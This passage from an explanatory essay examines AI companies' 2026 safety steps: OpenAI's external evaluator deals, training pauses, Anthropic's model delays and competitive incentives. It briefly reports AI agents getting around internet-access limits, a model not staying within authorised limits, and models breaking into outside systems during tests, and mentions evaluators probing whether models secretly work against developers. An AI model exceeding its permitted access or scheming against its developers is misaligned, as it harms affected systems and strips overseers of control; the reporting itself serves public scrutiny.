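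OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it fired three employees who it said had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make evaluators less useful whatever the reason for the firings.

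On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes some of the terms. Apollo would have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI could remove confidential details from Apollo's reports, but it couldn't remove a finding simply because it was unflattering. If Apollo learned something from an employee and couldn't establish it independently, it would need OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it, though it could tell readers if OpenAI refused.

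These terms give the evaluators less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo had to involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with employees the company hadn't approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

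Neither California's lawsuit nor the White House accord can have started the process that led to OpenAI's agreement, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* suggests that political pressure forced the company to act. California had just sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, but OpenAI was already finalising the contracts in October. Altman made his pledge more than two weeks before the accord.

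However, the accord, a weak agreement that everyone signed, may have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of Altman's stronger pledge. When OpenAI announced the programme, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the easier standard.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, each time after something had gone wrong. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause training. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some training of its newest models, and in September it stopped again after an agent got around limits on its internet access. That month Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal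 tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training that summer, after its own models broke into outside systems during tests.

These decisions slowed the companies in a close race, and some of the people who made them were no doubt frightened. But an executive with no scruples might have done the same, because another attack would have brought more lawsuits and perhaps strict laws, and few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

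The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is harder to explain as damage control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using each new one to improve the abilities of its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

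Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is finished. The prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The company released two new models on 9 November, listed its shares on 19 November, and on 30 November presented the delay as leadership on safety.

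The prospectus supports both sides. Even the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble. But according to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the model from theft. A stolen model would also be a commercial disaster, so owners who cared only about money might have taken the same precaution.

Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. The rise is therefore weak evidence that restraint had become good for business. Anthropic's staff changes may be stronger evidence that it made a sacrifice. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow,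 including people who had led work on making the models more capable. An outside evaluator could check these moves more easily than a cancelled date in a calendar.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds it so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines that six more generations of models might follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days at most, and probably less, since researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days. Anthropic could have adopted the longer wait by itself, but that would have put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He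 also says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

### Who followed

| Step | When in 2026 | Cost to the firm | Self-interested explanation | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | Before the July attack | Military business | Reputation with staff and customers | Reportedly not, though many of their staff wanted to |
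| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Months of its lead, by its own estimate | Fear of liability | Unclear |
| Employees' letter | One week after OpenAI disclosed the attack | Almost nothing | Rules would bind competitors too | People from several firms signed together |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | Promised in September, began in October | Some secrecy | Public trust before a listing | OpenAI, in part |
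| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | July to September, after incidents | Weeks of training and a launch | Lawsuits, unsafe product | Anthropic, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Announced in November | At least six weeks | Protection from theft, publicity | No sign of it by early December |

Governments gave the companies little reason to expect that everyone would slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Hassabis supported the proposal, but Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google broke no promise, because supporting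 the proposal hadn't committed it to any particular delay, but Anthropic announced its pause while one of its strongest competitors was releasing models quickly.

Others object to the slowdown itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. That would give them a selfish reason to ask for laws, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic accepted some delay before any law existed.

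In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that one firm's good conduct can spread to others. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure.

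Like the boycott in the firms' game, this turns other people's principles into a narrow incentive for rivals, who fear losing good engineers. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that would hurt a rival less than losing the recruits. Filters against biological weapons fit that description, but giving up half of one's lead probably doesn't.

Amodei accepts that the mechanism works better for a company that is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this undermines the strategy, because a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes its rivals race. He would find this trade-off more acceptable if the example were good enough, but he considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate. Amodei also says the mechanism still works to some extent for a company that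 is behind, so a company could give up first place and keep part of its influence.
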